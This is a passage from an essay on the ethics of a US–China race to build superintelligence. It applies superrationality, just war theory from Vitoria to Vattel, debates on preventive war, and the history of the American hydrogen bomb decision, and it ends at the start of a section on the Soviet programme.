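Causal decision theorists, who hold that people should judge an act only by what it causes, think you should defect even so. Your decision doesn't affect your copy's, so you will score more by defecting whatever your copy does. They say cooperating would give you good news about your copy's choice without changing it. Similarly, if a gene caused both a taste for liquorice and heart disease, learning that you disliked liquorice would be good news, but giving it up would do nothing for your heart. Defenders of superrationality reply that people who cooperate with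 their copies end up better off than people who don't. Parfit's altruists said much the same to their self-interested critics, who could answer that each altruist would have scored still more by defecting. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

Governments can leave this question unsettled because they are poor copies of each other. Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that counted against all the others. Two cooperators got $3 each from their pairing and two defectors got $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Only six friends cooperated, earning $15 each, while the fourteen defectors earned $43 each. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better bet only if the other player has more than a 71% chance of making the same choice as you. Two of the friends picked at random would have matched only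 56% of the time, even though Hofstadter had chosen people he thought likely to see the point.

An arms race can require a much closer match between the two sides. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a state lost 10 if only its rival armed, Hofstadter's reasoning supports holding back only if the rival is about 95% likely to make the same choice. The American and Chinese governments have different institutions, information and values, and one is ahead of the other. Each government's decision also comes from bargaining among many officials and companies, rather than from one person's reasoning.

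A weaker link between the two states' choices could still matter in a stag hunt. In the earlier example, a state that thought its rival equally likely to arm or not should have armed. Suppose instead that the state should put the chance of its rival's restraint at 60% given its own restraint, and at 40% given that it arms, because its own choice is evidence of what the rival will do. Holding back would then have an expected score of −4, against −4.6 for arming. A causal decision theorist would still reject this calculation unless holding back influenced the rival.

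In practice, a rival can see new data centres and will often react to them. Superrationality adds most when neither side can see the other's choice, as with secret research. Parfit thought such research was the part of the Soviet-American arms race most like a true prisoner's dilemma. But secrecy also makes it hard for either government to know how closely the other's reasoning resembles its own.

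## Can both sides of a war be in the right?

By the sixteenth century, European theologians and lawyers were arguing about a version of the symmetry objection, asking whether both sides of a war could be in the right. A ruler who goes to war usually gives a reason, and the enemy can often give the same one. Most of these writers thought that at least one ruler must then be mistaken, but they disagreed about whether anyone could tell which, and about what the rulers should do while this was unclear.

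### Why a war should have only one just side

Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian, lectured on the subject in connection with Spain's conquest of the Americas. In *The Second Relectio*, he holds that the only just cause for starting a war is having been wronged. If one side is fighting to right a real wrong, the other is resisting a just demand, so they cannot both be in the right. He also argues from the rule that nobody may kill the innocent. If both sides had a just cause, every soldier would be innocent and nobody could lawfully kill anyone, so the war would not be just.

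Vitoria uses this reasoning to show that a ruler may not fight to enlarge an empire. If that were a just cause, the enemy might have an equally good one, which would lead to the contradiction. This early form of the symmetry objection works well against reasons that appeal to a side's own advantage, because both sides of nearly any war would gain from winning it. A government gives this kind of reason if it races for its own advantage, but not if it relies on a neutral ranking.

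Vitoria also says that a ruler's belief in his cause is not enough to make his war just. Rulers "nearly always think theirs is a just cause", so if belief were enough, very many wars would be just on both sides. The belief has to meet the standard of a wise person's judgement. A ruler must examine the case with great care, listen to those who oppose the war, and consult people who speak freely and without anger or greed. Since a king could easily be wrong, many wise and upright people should share the decision. Councillors who could have prevented an unjust war by examining its causes, but didn't, share the guilt.

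Vitoria expects less of ordinary subjects, who may trust their ruler when they are in doubt. But anyone convinced that a war is unjust must refuse to fight. Some wars are so plainly unjust that ignorance doesn't excuse even common soldiers, just as it didn't excuse the soldiers who crucified Christ on Pilate's orders.

He does allow that both sides may be free of blame. Theologians called ignorance "invincible" if a person could not have overcome it with reasonable care. When one side is in the right and the other fights out of invincible ignorance, the first side's war is just in itself, while the other's is "just" only in the sense that good faith excuses it.

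### The case for justice on both sides

Alberico Gentili, an Italian lawyer who worked in England while it was at war with Spain, went further in *De Iure Belli* (1588–98). Panizza (2005) explains in *Political Theory and Jurisprudence in Gentili's De Iure Belli* that the Spanish theologians saw a just war as carrying out a sentence on a wrongdoer. Gentili saw war as a duel between equals, in which each side needs only a plausible claim. A person who sues on reasonable grounds and loses has not committed an injustice, and Gentili asked why war should be different.

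Gentili also argued from human ignorance. He accepted that the "purest and truest form of justice" would not allow both parties to be right, but he thought people saw it only dimly. Since they usually cannot tell which side is right, he preferred to assume that both are. Even when one side was clearly unjust, he thought the laws of war should apply to both.

Gentili concluded more than this argument supports. It shows that when nobody can tell which of two rulers owns a province, both may have a plausible claim and outsiders may have good reason to treat them alike, but it does not follow that both own the province.

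The comparison with a lawsuit is also weak, because a war has no judge to weigh the evidence. Gentili thought that victory would settle whose claim was lawful. The eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel called this kind of view absurd, since victory usually goes to the strong and prudent rather than the just. Winning a race to superintelligence would likewise show which side was faster or richer, but not whose victory was better for the world.

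Catholic theologians traditionally thought that a war just on both sides was logically impossible. *Seventeenth-Century Scotism and the War Just on Both Sides* (Schwartz, 2022) describes two Irish Franciscans who dissented, Aodh Mac Cathmhaoil and John Punch. Both were Scotists, followers of the medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus, and they accepted on theological grounds that such a war was possible. But Punch left the rest of just war theory unchanged, and Schwartz can only conjecture why.

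Many of the theologians who wanted to exclude such wars also held that a person may act on a "probable" opinion, meaning one with respectable support, even if the opposite opinion has more. This created a further difficulty, because two rulers might each act on a probable opinion that the other's cause was unjust. An earlier book by Schwartz has a chapter on how to block this result, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Anyone who says that a government may race as long as it has a respectable case for doing so faces the same difficulty, because both governments will probably have one.

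### What to do in doubt

The Dutch lawyer Hugo Grotius thought much of the dispute came from using the word "just" in several senses. In *On Doubtful Causes*, a chapter of *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), he separates the justice of an act from the justice of the person who does it. An act of war cannot be just on both sides, because no moral principle can require people in the same circumstances both to do something and not to do it. But both rulers may be free of blame, because people act unjustly only if they know they are doing so. Grotius adds that a war may be just on both sides in its legal effects, since even an imperfect title can give its holder certain rights.

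Grotius says that a guardian who goes to court for a child should not give up even a doubtful claim, since the claim belongs to the child. This example might appeal to a president who defends racing as a duty to the nation, since a president also acts on behalf of other people. But the child can lose only what is in dispute in the lawsuit, while a race to superintelligence might kill the citizens whose interests the president is protecting.

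Grotius also advises rulers who do not know whether they are in the right in a dispute that might lead to war. When the arguments are evenly balanced and lives are at stake, they should choose peace as the safer course, just as it is better to acquit the guilty than to condemn the innocent. The earlier calculation about racing gives a similar result, since a government that is only 50% confident in its own side cannot justify adding any danger.

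Grotius says that states can hold a conference, accept an arbitrator or even draw lots before fighting. He puts a heavier duty to avoid war on the side that wants to take the disputed thing from its current holder. A ruler who knows his claim is just, but cannot prove the other side is in the wrong, may not go to war over it. By that standard, a government could not start a war based on secret intelligence it could not show to anyone else.

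Vitoria gives the example of Burgundy. If the King of France lawfully holds it, the Emperor may not take it by force merely because the king's title is doubtful. The king must examine his title honestly and listen to the other side, but if the doubt remains he may keep the province. If the last lord has died and nobody holds the province, a claimant who is offered a fair division must accept it, even if he is strong enough to seize the whole. Grotius likewise says that a claimant who refuses to divide something nobody holds may be acting unjustly.

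Nobody yet possesses superintelligence, so it is more like the vacant province than like Burgundy under the French king. If the rule carries over, a government that turned down a fair offer to share the benefits, or to hold back together, would be in the wrong. Being ahead in the race would not excuse it, because the leader does not yet possess superintelligence either.

A defender of racing can point to an exception in Grotius. He says that a person who must do one of two doubtful things should choose the one that seems less unjust, because the lesser evil "assumes the appearance of a virtue". If holding back would give a worse rival control of the world, it might not be the safer course. This is a fair reply, but the exception applies only when there is no third choice. A government that has not seriously tried to negotiate can't yet know that it must either race or lose.

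### Common rules without a judge

Vattel agreed with Vitoria that a war cannot be just on both sides, because one party claims a right that the other denies, and contradictory claims cannot both be true. But he also thought that states were equals with no judge above them, so none could pass sentence on another. If each side claimed all the rights of war for itself and treated its enemy as a robber, the fighting would become bloodier and harder to end.

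Vattel's solution was to treat a properly conducted war as just on both sides in its outward effects, so that whatever one side may do, the other may do too. This gives the unjust side impunity without justifying it. Vattel compares that side to a debtor whose creditor has waited too long to sue. The law lets the debtor refuse to pay, but he still does wrong by refusing. Other states remain free to decide which side is right and to help it.

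The philosopher Michael Walzer defended a similar equality among soldiers in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that a state that starts a war of aggression does wrong, but its soldiers have the same right to fight as the soldiers who resist them. His main reason is that soldiers on both sides lose their right not to be attacked because they endanger other people. McMahan (2012) objects in *War* that in ordinary self-defence, a victim who fights back also endangers the attacker, but the attacker does not thereby gain a right to kill the victim.

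Defenders of equality also say that soldiers accept the risk of attack when they put on a uniform, or that wars do less damage if both sides believe they are permitted to kill soldiers but nobody else. The second reason is close to Vattel's. It supports teaching soldiers a common rule, but such a rule can have good effects even if not every soldier who follows it is morally permitted to kill.

According to McMahan, having the same rules for both sides may also have done harm. By the nineteenth century, states claimed a right to go to war for any reason, and international law only limited how they fought. Leaders who expect the rules to limit the damage may be more willing to start a war. In his view, this arguably helped cause the First World War.

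### When two innocent people may fight

McMahan accepts that in rare cases each of two people may be justified in trying to kill the other. Suppose Roman guards drag two men into the Colosseum and tell them that both will die at once unless one kills the other. Both are innocent, and each wants only to survive. Each may fight, because it would make no sense to require both to sacrifice themselves when it is better that one lives. The example is a problem for Vitoria's argument, which assumes that nobody may ever intentionally kill an innocent person. But McMahan thinks wars are usually different, because one side is pursuing an unjust aim.

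In a 2008 exchange with McMahan, Uwe Steinhoff argued from a more common situation in war. A bombing raid may be justified even though it will kill some innocent civilians. Those civilians have done nothing to lose their right to defend themselves, and soldiers on their side may defend them. Both the pilot who flies the raid and a gunner on the ground who shoots at the plane may then be justified.

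This defence works only if people may give extra weight to their own lives or to the lives of those in their care. If the gunner had to count every life equally, and the raid would save more lives than it took, he would have to let the plane through. These two ways of weighing lives differ as relative and neutral rankings do.

### Facts, evidence and excuses

In both of those examples, the people fighting know the facts. Governments that race because they fear each other may be wrong about the facts, and a different example shows what follows if they are.

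Two patrol boats from rival countries pass each other at night on a lake that forms their border. Smugglers on an island between them fire at both. Each captain sees flashes in the direction of the other boat and feels shots hit the hull. Each country's boats have opened fire without warning before, so any sensible officer would think it was happening again. The captains have a few seconds to decide, and they fire at each other at the same moment.

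An act is objectively justified if it is right given the facts. Neither captain was justified in this sense, because neither boat had attacked the other. An act is justified by the evidence if it would be right in the situation that a careful person would infer from the available information. Both captains met this standard. An excuse concedes that the act was wrong but denies that the person is fully to blame. Some philosophers think that good but misleading evidence provides only an excuse.

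Changing what happened to one of the captains separates the three.

| What happened | Justified by the facts | Justified by the evidence | Is the captain to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other boat really attacked | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smugglers' shots seemed to come from the other boat | No | Yes | No |
| The captain, after three nights without sleep, mistook thunder for gunfire | No | No | Perhaps a little |
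| The captain had a warning about the smugglers and didn't bother to read it | No | No | Yes |

Vitoria and Grotius could call both captains in the original story blameless without calling either attack just. Even if the two sides of a war cannot both be just, both can be wrong, as they are in this story.

The distinction matters most to other people. If one captain were objectively justified, a third boat might rightly help him. Since neither is, someone on the shore who knew about the smugglers should help neither and try to get both to stop, even though both captains had excellent evidence.

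Once the captains have fired, each really is under attack and may have a right to shoot back until the other agrees to stop, just as each of the two men in the Colosseum had a right to go on fighting. But each captain also has a strong reason to signal for a ceasefire, because both would live if both stopped. The men in the Colosseum did not have that option, since the guards would have killed them both if they had refused to fight.

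### Governments that race in good faith

Two governments can be in the same position as the captains. Each might have good evidence that the other has a secret programme to build superintelligence when in fact neither does. If both then start to race, the facts don't justify either of them, but their evidence may justify both, and perhaps neither deserves blame. If they instead disagree about whose victory would be worse for everyone, whichever is wrong may have made an honest mistake.

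A good excuse would not give anyone else a reason to support the race. A third country that knew the truth should try to stop both governments, just as the person on the shore should try to stop both captains. The excuse would also end when the government learned of its mistake. Vattel says a nation that discovers it has fought an unjust war must give back what it took, even if its soldiers fought in good faith. Likewise, a government that found out its rival had never been racing would have to stop, and could not fairly keep using its lead to dominate that rival.

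Governments may also have a weaker excuse than they suppose. Many officials are in doubt rather than invincibly ignorant, because they know they are unsure what their rival intends and how dangerous the technology is. Vitoria and Grotius both tell people in doubt to investigate before they act, and an official who has heard the symmetry objection has one more reason to investigate. Grotius's advice to take the safer course also favours restraint, at least until a rival has refused every reasonable offer.

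Vattel's approach suggests that the two governments could, without settling who is right, accept the same rules about testing models, protecting them from theft and reporting accidents. For example, a ban on releasing models that fail a certain safety test would bind American and Chinese companies equally, and neither government would have to concede that the other's political system was as good as its own.

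McMahan's account of the laws of war gives a reason to think such rules might hold. Breaking a rule of war seldom wins the war and usually provokes the enemy to break the rule as well, so both sides often do better by keeping it. But fear of retaliation protects a rule only if the other side would survive the first violation. If skipping safety tests could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, that fear would no longer protect a rule requiring the tests.

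Shared safety rules might also make racing look respectable, as the laws of war may have done for war. A government could pass every agreed test and still be wrong to build superintelligence. Vattel likewise thought a state could follow all the rules of war while fighting for an unjust cause.

### How racing differs from war

A country that trains a powerful model in its own data centre has not attacked anyone. Vitoria requires that a state be wronged before it starts a war, but a government does not ordinarily need a grievance to build something at home. Defenders of racing can therefore say that just war theory sets too high a standard for racing.

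A state that races because its rival is racing can't claim the permissions that come with self-defence. A state under attack may do things that would otherwise be wrong, but a state whose rival is only building has not been attacked. Grotius denied that fear of a neighbour's growing strength was enough by itself to justify war. Also, most of the people a race endangers belong to neither government.

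Governments also have more time than the captains on the lake. They can spend months talking to each other, exchanging information about their projects and asking outsiders to check it. The longer they have, the harder it is to call their ignorance invincible. Even an official who expects superintelligence within a year has time to ask the other side what it is doing and to propose a way of checking the answer.

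Over time, a government can learn a good deal about whether its rival is building a large AI system, but much less about how the rival would behave after winning. Mistakes about whether the rival is building one will therefore stop being excusable sooner than mistakes about how it would behave.

Mistakes in a race may also be harder to repair than mistakes in a war. Vattel wrote that a ruler who wages an unjust war must return the prisoners, rebuild ruined families and pay for the damage, though he admitted that much of it would be beyond repair. If two governments raced in good faith and lost control of what they built, there might be nobody left to compensate.

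## Does fear of a rival justify putting everyone at risk?

Of all the reasons states give for going to war, fear of what a rival may do later is the closest to the reason governments give for racing. A state that attacks out of this fear, before any threat is imminent, is fighting a preventive war. In September 2002 the George W. Bush administration claimed a right to start such wars. It called them preemptive, but preemption normally means striking an enemy who is about to attack. Six months later the United States invaded Iraq, largely because it believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but it found none. The invasion led philosophers to debate whether preventive war can ever be right.

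### If every state may strike first

In a 2004 article (central sections translated into Russian as *Превентивная война*), the American legal philosopher David Luban reduces the case for preventive war to two claims, that the state's security is worth defending and that fighting now is better than fighting later. Both may be true of a particular war, but Luban asks what would happen if most states usually followed a rule that let any of them act on such claims.

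A rule like that would allow many wars. Former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger warned before the invasion of Iraq that the rule would entitle India and Pakistan to attack each other. Luban adds North Korea and Japan, Israel and Syria, and the two superpowers during the Cold War.

The decision to fight would also depend on forecasting a rival's behaviour, which people are bad at. Honest officials can study the same rival and disagree about what it will do in ten years, and its own leaders may not know. Once the war has started, nobody can find out whether the forecast was right.

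Above all, the rule would create new threats. If my rival may attack me because of a forecast I can't predict, I have to treat him as a danger, and the rule then allows me to attack too. Luban borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which I have to shoot my rival in self-defence to stop him from shooting me in self-defence.

Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, explains how a ban on striking first makes waiting safer for both sides. If states seldom strike first, I can usually wait safely. My rival knows this and has little reason to expect an attack from me, so he can wait safely too, which makes waiting safer still for me. Under a general permission to strike first, each state's fear of attack makes it more likely to strike, which gives the other more to fear, even if neither wishes the other any harm.

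Luban also expects some governments to abuse the permission by exaggerating threats. He gives this less weight because his other objections apply even when every government is honest.

### How good the evidence would have to be

Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, argues that sufficiently strong evidence can justify a preventive war. Suppose, for example, that a neighbour has attacked your family before and has sworn to do it again. He has just received a mortar, the police won't help, and once he fires it your family will die. You don't know whether he will fire tomorrow or next month. Dipert thinks you may attack him first, provided the evidence is overwhelming and comes from sources that have usually been right.

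In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, Vergara likewise argues that certainty matters more than timing. Suppose that a state can defend itself only by striking now. Striking seems wrong if there is a 5% chance that its enemy will attack in three days, but reasonable if there is a 95% chance of an attack in ten years. Vergara calls a strike against a nearly certain threat preemption, however distant the threat is, and denies that an uncertain threat can ever justify war.

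A high probability can be misleading if it builds up over many years. Luban calculates that a rival with a 10% chance of attacking each year has an 80% chance of attacking within a little over 15 years. But a yearly chance of 10% suggests that the rival does not currently intend to attack, and Luban thinks a state should judge its rival by its record, policies and plans. The same caution applies to the claim that China is bound to race sooner or later. If China had a 10% chance each year of starting a crash programme, it would probably start one within 15 years, but that would not show that it was planning one now.

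Dipert also disputes the prediction that a general permission would lead to more wars. He ran computer simulations in which pairs of programs played a prisoner's dilemma thousands of times. Some programs mostly copied their opponent's last move. Others could also attack first when the opponent was about to attack, but they sometimes did so by mistake. These preventive programs often did better, and some settings led to less total destruction. When mistaken attacks rose well above 10%, both sides suffered more. Dipert concludes that every state could safely follow some policy of preventive war if states judged correctly about nine times in ten.

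The simulations are weak evidence against Luban. Dipert says the 10% figure depends heavily on the scores he assigned to each outcome. His programs also knew something about their opponent's next move, which governments have to guess. And he set the rate of unprovoked attacks in advance, whereas Luban worries that the permission itself would make states more likely to attack. Iraq shows how hard it would be to judge correctly nine times in ten. Dipert still thought in 2006 that it had been highly rational to believe Iraq had chemical weapons, though he doubted the threat from them would have justified the war.

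### The exception for rogue states

Luban would allow a preventive war only against a "rogue state", one that is militaristic, has an ideology that approves of violence, has a record of acting on that ideology, and is building up the means to threaten others. He points to the mid-1930s, when British and French leaders could have stopped Hitler with less loss and had good reason not to believe his promises of peace. He would let only the threatened state attack. Luban thinks that even if Iraq had been building new weapons, it would have used them against Iran or perhaps Israel, so the United States would have had no right to start a preventive war.

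The threat must also be to people's basic rights rather than their prosperity. Otherwise, Luban says, Japan could have justified attacking Pearl Harbor, since the American navy could cut off the imports that Japan's economy depended on. A government that races mainly to keep its companies ahead of foreign competitors could not use his exception either.

But somebody has to decide which states are rogues. Shue complains that in practice the term means whichever governments the Bush administration calls rogue states at any given time. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, recalls that the administration accused Iraq of having weapons of mass destruction, having recently fought aggressive wars and repeatedly threatening the United States. Critics pointed out that the United States also had such weapons, had fought aggressive wars and was threatening Iraq. American officials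 could answer that only Iraq's threats were unjust, but McMahan observes that most citizens of most countries likewise believe their own side's threats are just.

Shue says that threatening an enemy who will attack anyway, like the greedy states described earlier, adds little to the danger. The mistake is to threaten governments that would have left you alone, because the threat gives them a reason to strike first. Shue therefore wants any list of targets to be precise and stable. Similarly, an American president who calls China an implacable enemy may do little harm if China is one, but a great deal if it isn't.

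Luban says that nobody has yet given a good enough argument for granting the United States a special permission on the grounds that it is powerful and defends a world order based on human rights. He does not rule out such a double standard in principle.

### Whether the people attacked have done anything

McMahan's objection to preventive war concerns the people it kills. He imagines a five-year-old boy with genes that give him more than a 99% chance of becoming a serial killer, even with the best treatment. Many people would reluctantly agree to keep the boy away from others for life. But he has committed no crime, so society would wrong him by isolating him, and McMahan thinks it would owe him as normal and happy a life as possible in return.

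In another example, a disease is about to paralyse you temporarily, and an enemy's diary contains his detailed plan to kill you while you are helpless. Nobody else will protect you. McMahan thinks you could kill this man first without doing him an injustice, because he is morally responsible for the danger you face. In McMahan's terms, this man, unlike the boy, has made himself liable to attack.

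Most people who die in a preventive war are more like the boy. Political leaders plan the attack that the war is meant to prevent, while the soldiers may know nothing about the plans, and some will have left the army before any attack takes place. McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but that governments can very rarely justify one in practice. Part of the difficulty is getting enough evidence of what a state will do, since its behaviour depends on many officials with different aims, and even experts predict it badly.

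By this standard, Chinese leaders who planned to conquer other countries with superintelligence might make themselves liable to countermeasures. Their engineers would bear less responsibility, and most of China's 1.4 billion people would bear none. But the United States could not confine the dangers of racing to those leaders. If it lost control of its AI, everyone in both countries would be at risk.

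McMahan also thinks that people can become liable by bluffing. If I make a credible threat that I don't mean and you take reasonable steps to defend yourself, I am mainly responsible for the danger that follows. So a government that threatened, without meaning it, to use superintelligence to disarm its rival would have little ground to complain if the rival began to race.

### A permission to race that both sides could hold

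Building AI is not an attack, so governments might accept a more permissive rule for racing than for war. But racing is closer to an attack if one side is seeking the power to disarm the other. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war over superintelligence.

Luban's method is to ask what would happen if rivals held the same permission. The table applies it to four rules for racing.

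| A state may race if | If both rivals hold this permission |
|---|---|
| It fears that its rival might race | Each has more reason to fear the other, so both may start |
| It believes that it would be the better winner | Both probably believe this, so both may start |
| Its rival has shown that it means to conquer others | Each decides for itself whether the other qualifies |
| Its rival is already racing and has refused to stop | Neither may start, but a false alarm could set both off |

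A rule that depends on a developer's opinion of itself becomes more dangerous as more developers use it. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they can build superintelligence safely. If they judge independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one makes this mistake. Tan applies the term "unilateralist's curse" to a similar problem, in which total danger rises when developers act on the saviour premium described earlier.

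The last rule in the table would be the easiest for two frightened governments to accept. It also partly addresses Dipert's worry that a state's promise never to strike first would encourage its enemies to arm, because a state following this rule would still race against a rival that refused to stop.

False alarms are a serious problem. If each of two governments had a 5% chance per year of wrongly deciding that the other was racing, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be 64%. If they had to show their evidence to the rival and to outside experts first, and this cut each government's yearly chance to 1%, the ten-year figure would fall to 18%.

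Checking takes time, and a rival that really was racing would use that time to get further ahead. Shue says that a state facing what looks like an imminent attack should wait if its defence would probably succeed anyway, and may strike first only if waiting would be extremely harmful. Waiting is easier for a country with a comfortable lead, as Jervis's advice implied, so a country that is behind may be less willing to accept Shue's rule.

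Governments could also let an international body decide whether a country may race, instead of leaving that decision to each rival. The Carnegie Council summarises an article arguing that preventive force against terrorists is legitimate only if the United Nations Security Council authorises it. But the United States and China can each veto the Security Council's decisions, so it could not authorise either of them to race against the other.

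### The people outside the contest

About 1.4 billion people live in China and 350 million in the United States, out of a world population of roughly 8.3 billion, so nearly four in five people live in neither country. Some of them, such as the Dutch engineers who build machines for making advanced chips, contribute to the race and may bear a small share of the responsibility for it, but others, such as farmers in Malawi, bear none.

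Two drivers who race each other through a town can't complain much about the danger each poses to the other, but a pedestrian can complain about both, and their fear of losing doesn't justify endangering her. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country in an AI race might fall behind its rival, set off a war or lose control of AI. Falling behind mainly endangers the racing countries, but a nuclear war or a loss of control could kill people who never entered the race. If racing raised the chance that everyone dies by just one percentage point, the expected toll would be about 83 million people, some 65 million of them outside the two racing countries.

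McMahan's objection concerns innocent people whom a state deliberately attacks, so it doesn't settle whether racing is justified. A government that races doesn't aim to harm the farmer in Malawi. In this respect a race is more like Steinhoff's bombing raid, so the racers need to show who benefits from the race and that it does enough good to justify the danger.

They can reply that outsiders would also suffer if the worse side won. This is a much better reply than an appeal to mutual fear, because it means the race may improve the farmer's own prospects, so the farmer is not simply bearing a risk for the benefit of Americans.

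But outsiders, like the person in Kenya described earlier, have a reason to accept the risk only if a Chinese victory would be worse than an American one from an impartial standpoint. McMahan says that a state may override the rights of innocent people only if the consequences of not doing so would be disastrous "when considered impartially". Even outsiders who agree that a Chinese victory would be worse may think the difference is smaller than Americans do. In the earlier calculation, an American who thought a Chinese victory half as bad as losing control would accept up to 10 percentage points of added risk of losing control to cut the chance of that victory by 20 points. An outsider who thought it a fifth as bad would accept at most 4 points.

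If only the racers benefit, they should have to meet a much higher standard. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* makes this point about companies that might harm digital copies of human brains for the greater good. It notes that history is full of atrocities that people committed against outsiders to benefit their own group.

The racers also need evidence that outsiders could accept. Dipert thinks a state probably doesn't have good enough evidence for a preventive war if it can't persuade many like-minded countries, preferably ones with their own intelligence services. But he thought support from Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough for Iraq, despite opposition from France, Germany and others. A government that counts only its supporters can pass this test while being wrong about the facts. Washington would learn more by showing its evidence about China to countries that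 are allied with neither side and have nothing to gain by flattering the United States.

Some outsiders might object to a pause because they hope superintelligence will save their lives. A rule that required everyone's consent would therefore forbid both racing and stopping. It is more reasonable to ask the racers to justify racing with an argument that people in other countries can examine and challenge.

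Even a neutral ranking and good evidence would not justify racing if there were a safer way to prevent the worse victory. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety both with other countries and on its own, which would not require China's agreement. Stokes (2026), of the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, argues that successful talks with Beijing about military AI would reduce the risk of a conflict that would affect other countries. If China refused to take the talks seriously, the United States would look like the more responsible side, and outsiders would have reason to believe an American president who said there was no alternative to racing.

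If a race were the lesser evil, the racers would still owe something to the people they endangered, as society would to the boy in McMahan's example. They could promise other countries a share of the benefits and a say in the safety rules, but would have to do so before anyone knew who had won.

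## Why did both superpowers build the hydrogen bomb?

The United States and the Soviet Union both built the hydrogen bomb, and people on each side said they had to because the other side might otherwise be the only one to have it. Both governments have since released many papers from the time, which show what each knew about the other when it decided to build the bomb.

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium, while a hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to make hydrogen atoms fuse, which also releases energy. Too much uranium in one place starts reacting by itself, which limits the size of a fission bomb. Fusion fuel stays inert until ignited, so designers can make the explosion as large as they like by adding more of it.

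### The American debate

The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb on 29 August 1949, and President Harry Truman told the public on 23 September. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the test had come several months before their earliest estimate, according to the N.Z. Press Association report *U.S. DEFENCE AGAINST ATOMIC ATTACK*. The Atomic Energy Commission was the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons. Lewis Strauss, a commissioner, started a debate about the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", by writing a memorandum to the other four commissioners.

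The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out programme. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, answered on 30 October. Its members thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. An aircraft could probably carry one with hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing bombs, and a ship could carry one of any size. None of the eight members present supported an all-out programme. But they supported other work on nuclear weapons, and the same report urged the commission to look into producing more fissionable material and to speed up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

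The eight disagreed about how firmly the United States should commit itself to not building the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional promise and wrote that it "should never be produced", because it might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb and used it. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought it very likely that existing instruments could detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

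The commissioners were divided as well. *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), the memorandum their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent to Truman in November, records that three of the five recommended against building the hydrogen bomb at that time. Lilienthal thought Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap and easy answer to their military problems, and that a bigger bomb would make this worse. Henry Smyth pointed out that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling such weapons and to build the bomb if that failed. Dean said that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

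Supporters of the bomb replied within weeks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called sole Soviet possession "intolerable" and said that American restraint would not stop others from building the weapon. Strauss (1949), in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, wrote that the United States must be "as completely armed as any possible enemy". He did not think the Kremlin would believe an American renunciation. He also warned that if the United States changed its mind during a crisis, Moscow might take this as a sign of hostile intent.

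Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, made the fullest case for building the hydrogen bomb in a letter that the State Department later published as *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He argued that the bomb's opponents contradicted themselves by saying both that it was uniquely terrible and that it would add little to American strength. By his figures, destroying 1,000 square miles would take one large hydrogen bomb or about 143 existing atomic bombs, and he saw no moral difference between the two methods.

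The contradiction is less serious than McMahon made it sound. A bomb can be far worse for civilians without being much more useful to an army, if few military targets are large enough to need it. McMahon himself reported that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles. But he also argued that one side could use a few hydrogen bombs on the largest targets and save its atomic bombs for the enemy's air bases, leaving the enemy much less able to strike back.

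Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb since the war, was its leading scientific advocate. Herbert York, who later directed a weapons laboratory that Teller helped found, summarises the advocates' case in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. They held that the Soviet Union would eventually build a hydrogen bomb, so not building one would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender.

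### Truman's decision

Truman referred the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. In a report quoted in *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategy review that Truman ordered at the same time, they recommended a programme to find out whether the bomb was feasible and deferred the decision on stockpiling it. They foresaw that a successful test would greatly increase the pressure to produce the weapon. Oppenheimer's committee had already warned that nobody could learn whether the bomb worked without building and exploding one, so the feasibility programme was hard to separate from a programme to build the bomb.

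The three men met Truman on 31 January 1950. By a well-known account, he asked whether the Russians could do it and, when they said yes, replied that the United States had no choice. That day he announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a letter to Lilienthal, now in Truman's *President's Secretary's Files*, he left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department.

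Some accounts give the spy Klaus Fuchs a large part in this decision. Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to British investigators in late January, and the police arrested him on 2 February. *Truman announces development of H-bomb* (History.com, 2010) lists his exposure and the Soviet test among the events behind Truman's announcement. But Strauss, McMahon and the Joint Chiefs had made their case two months earlier without mentioning him. His arrest better explains why Truman approved a larger and more urgent programme in March.

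### The Soviet programme

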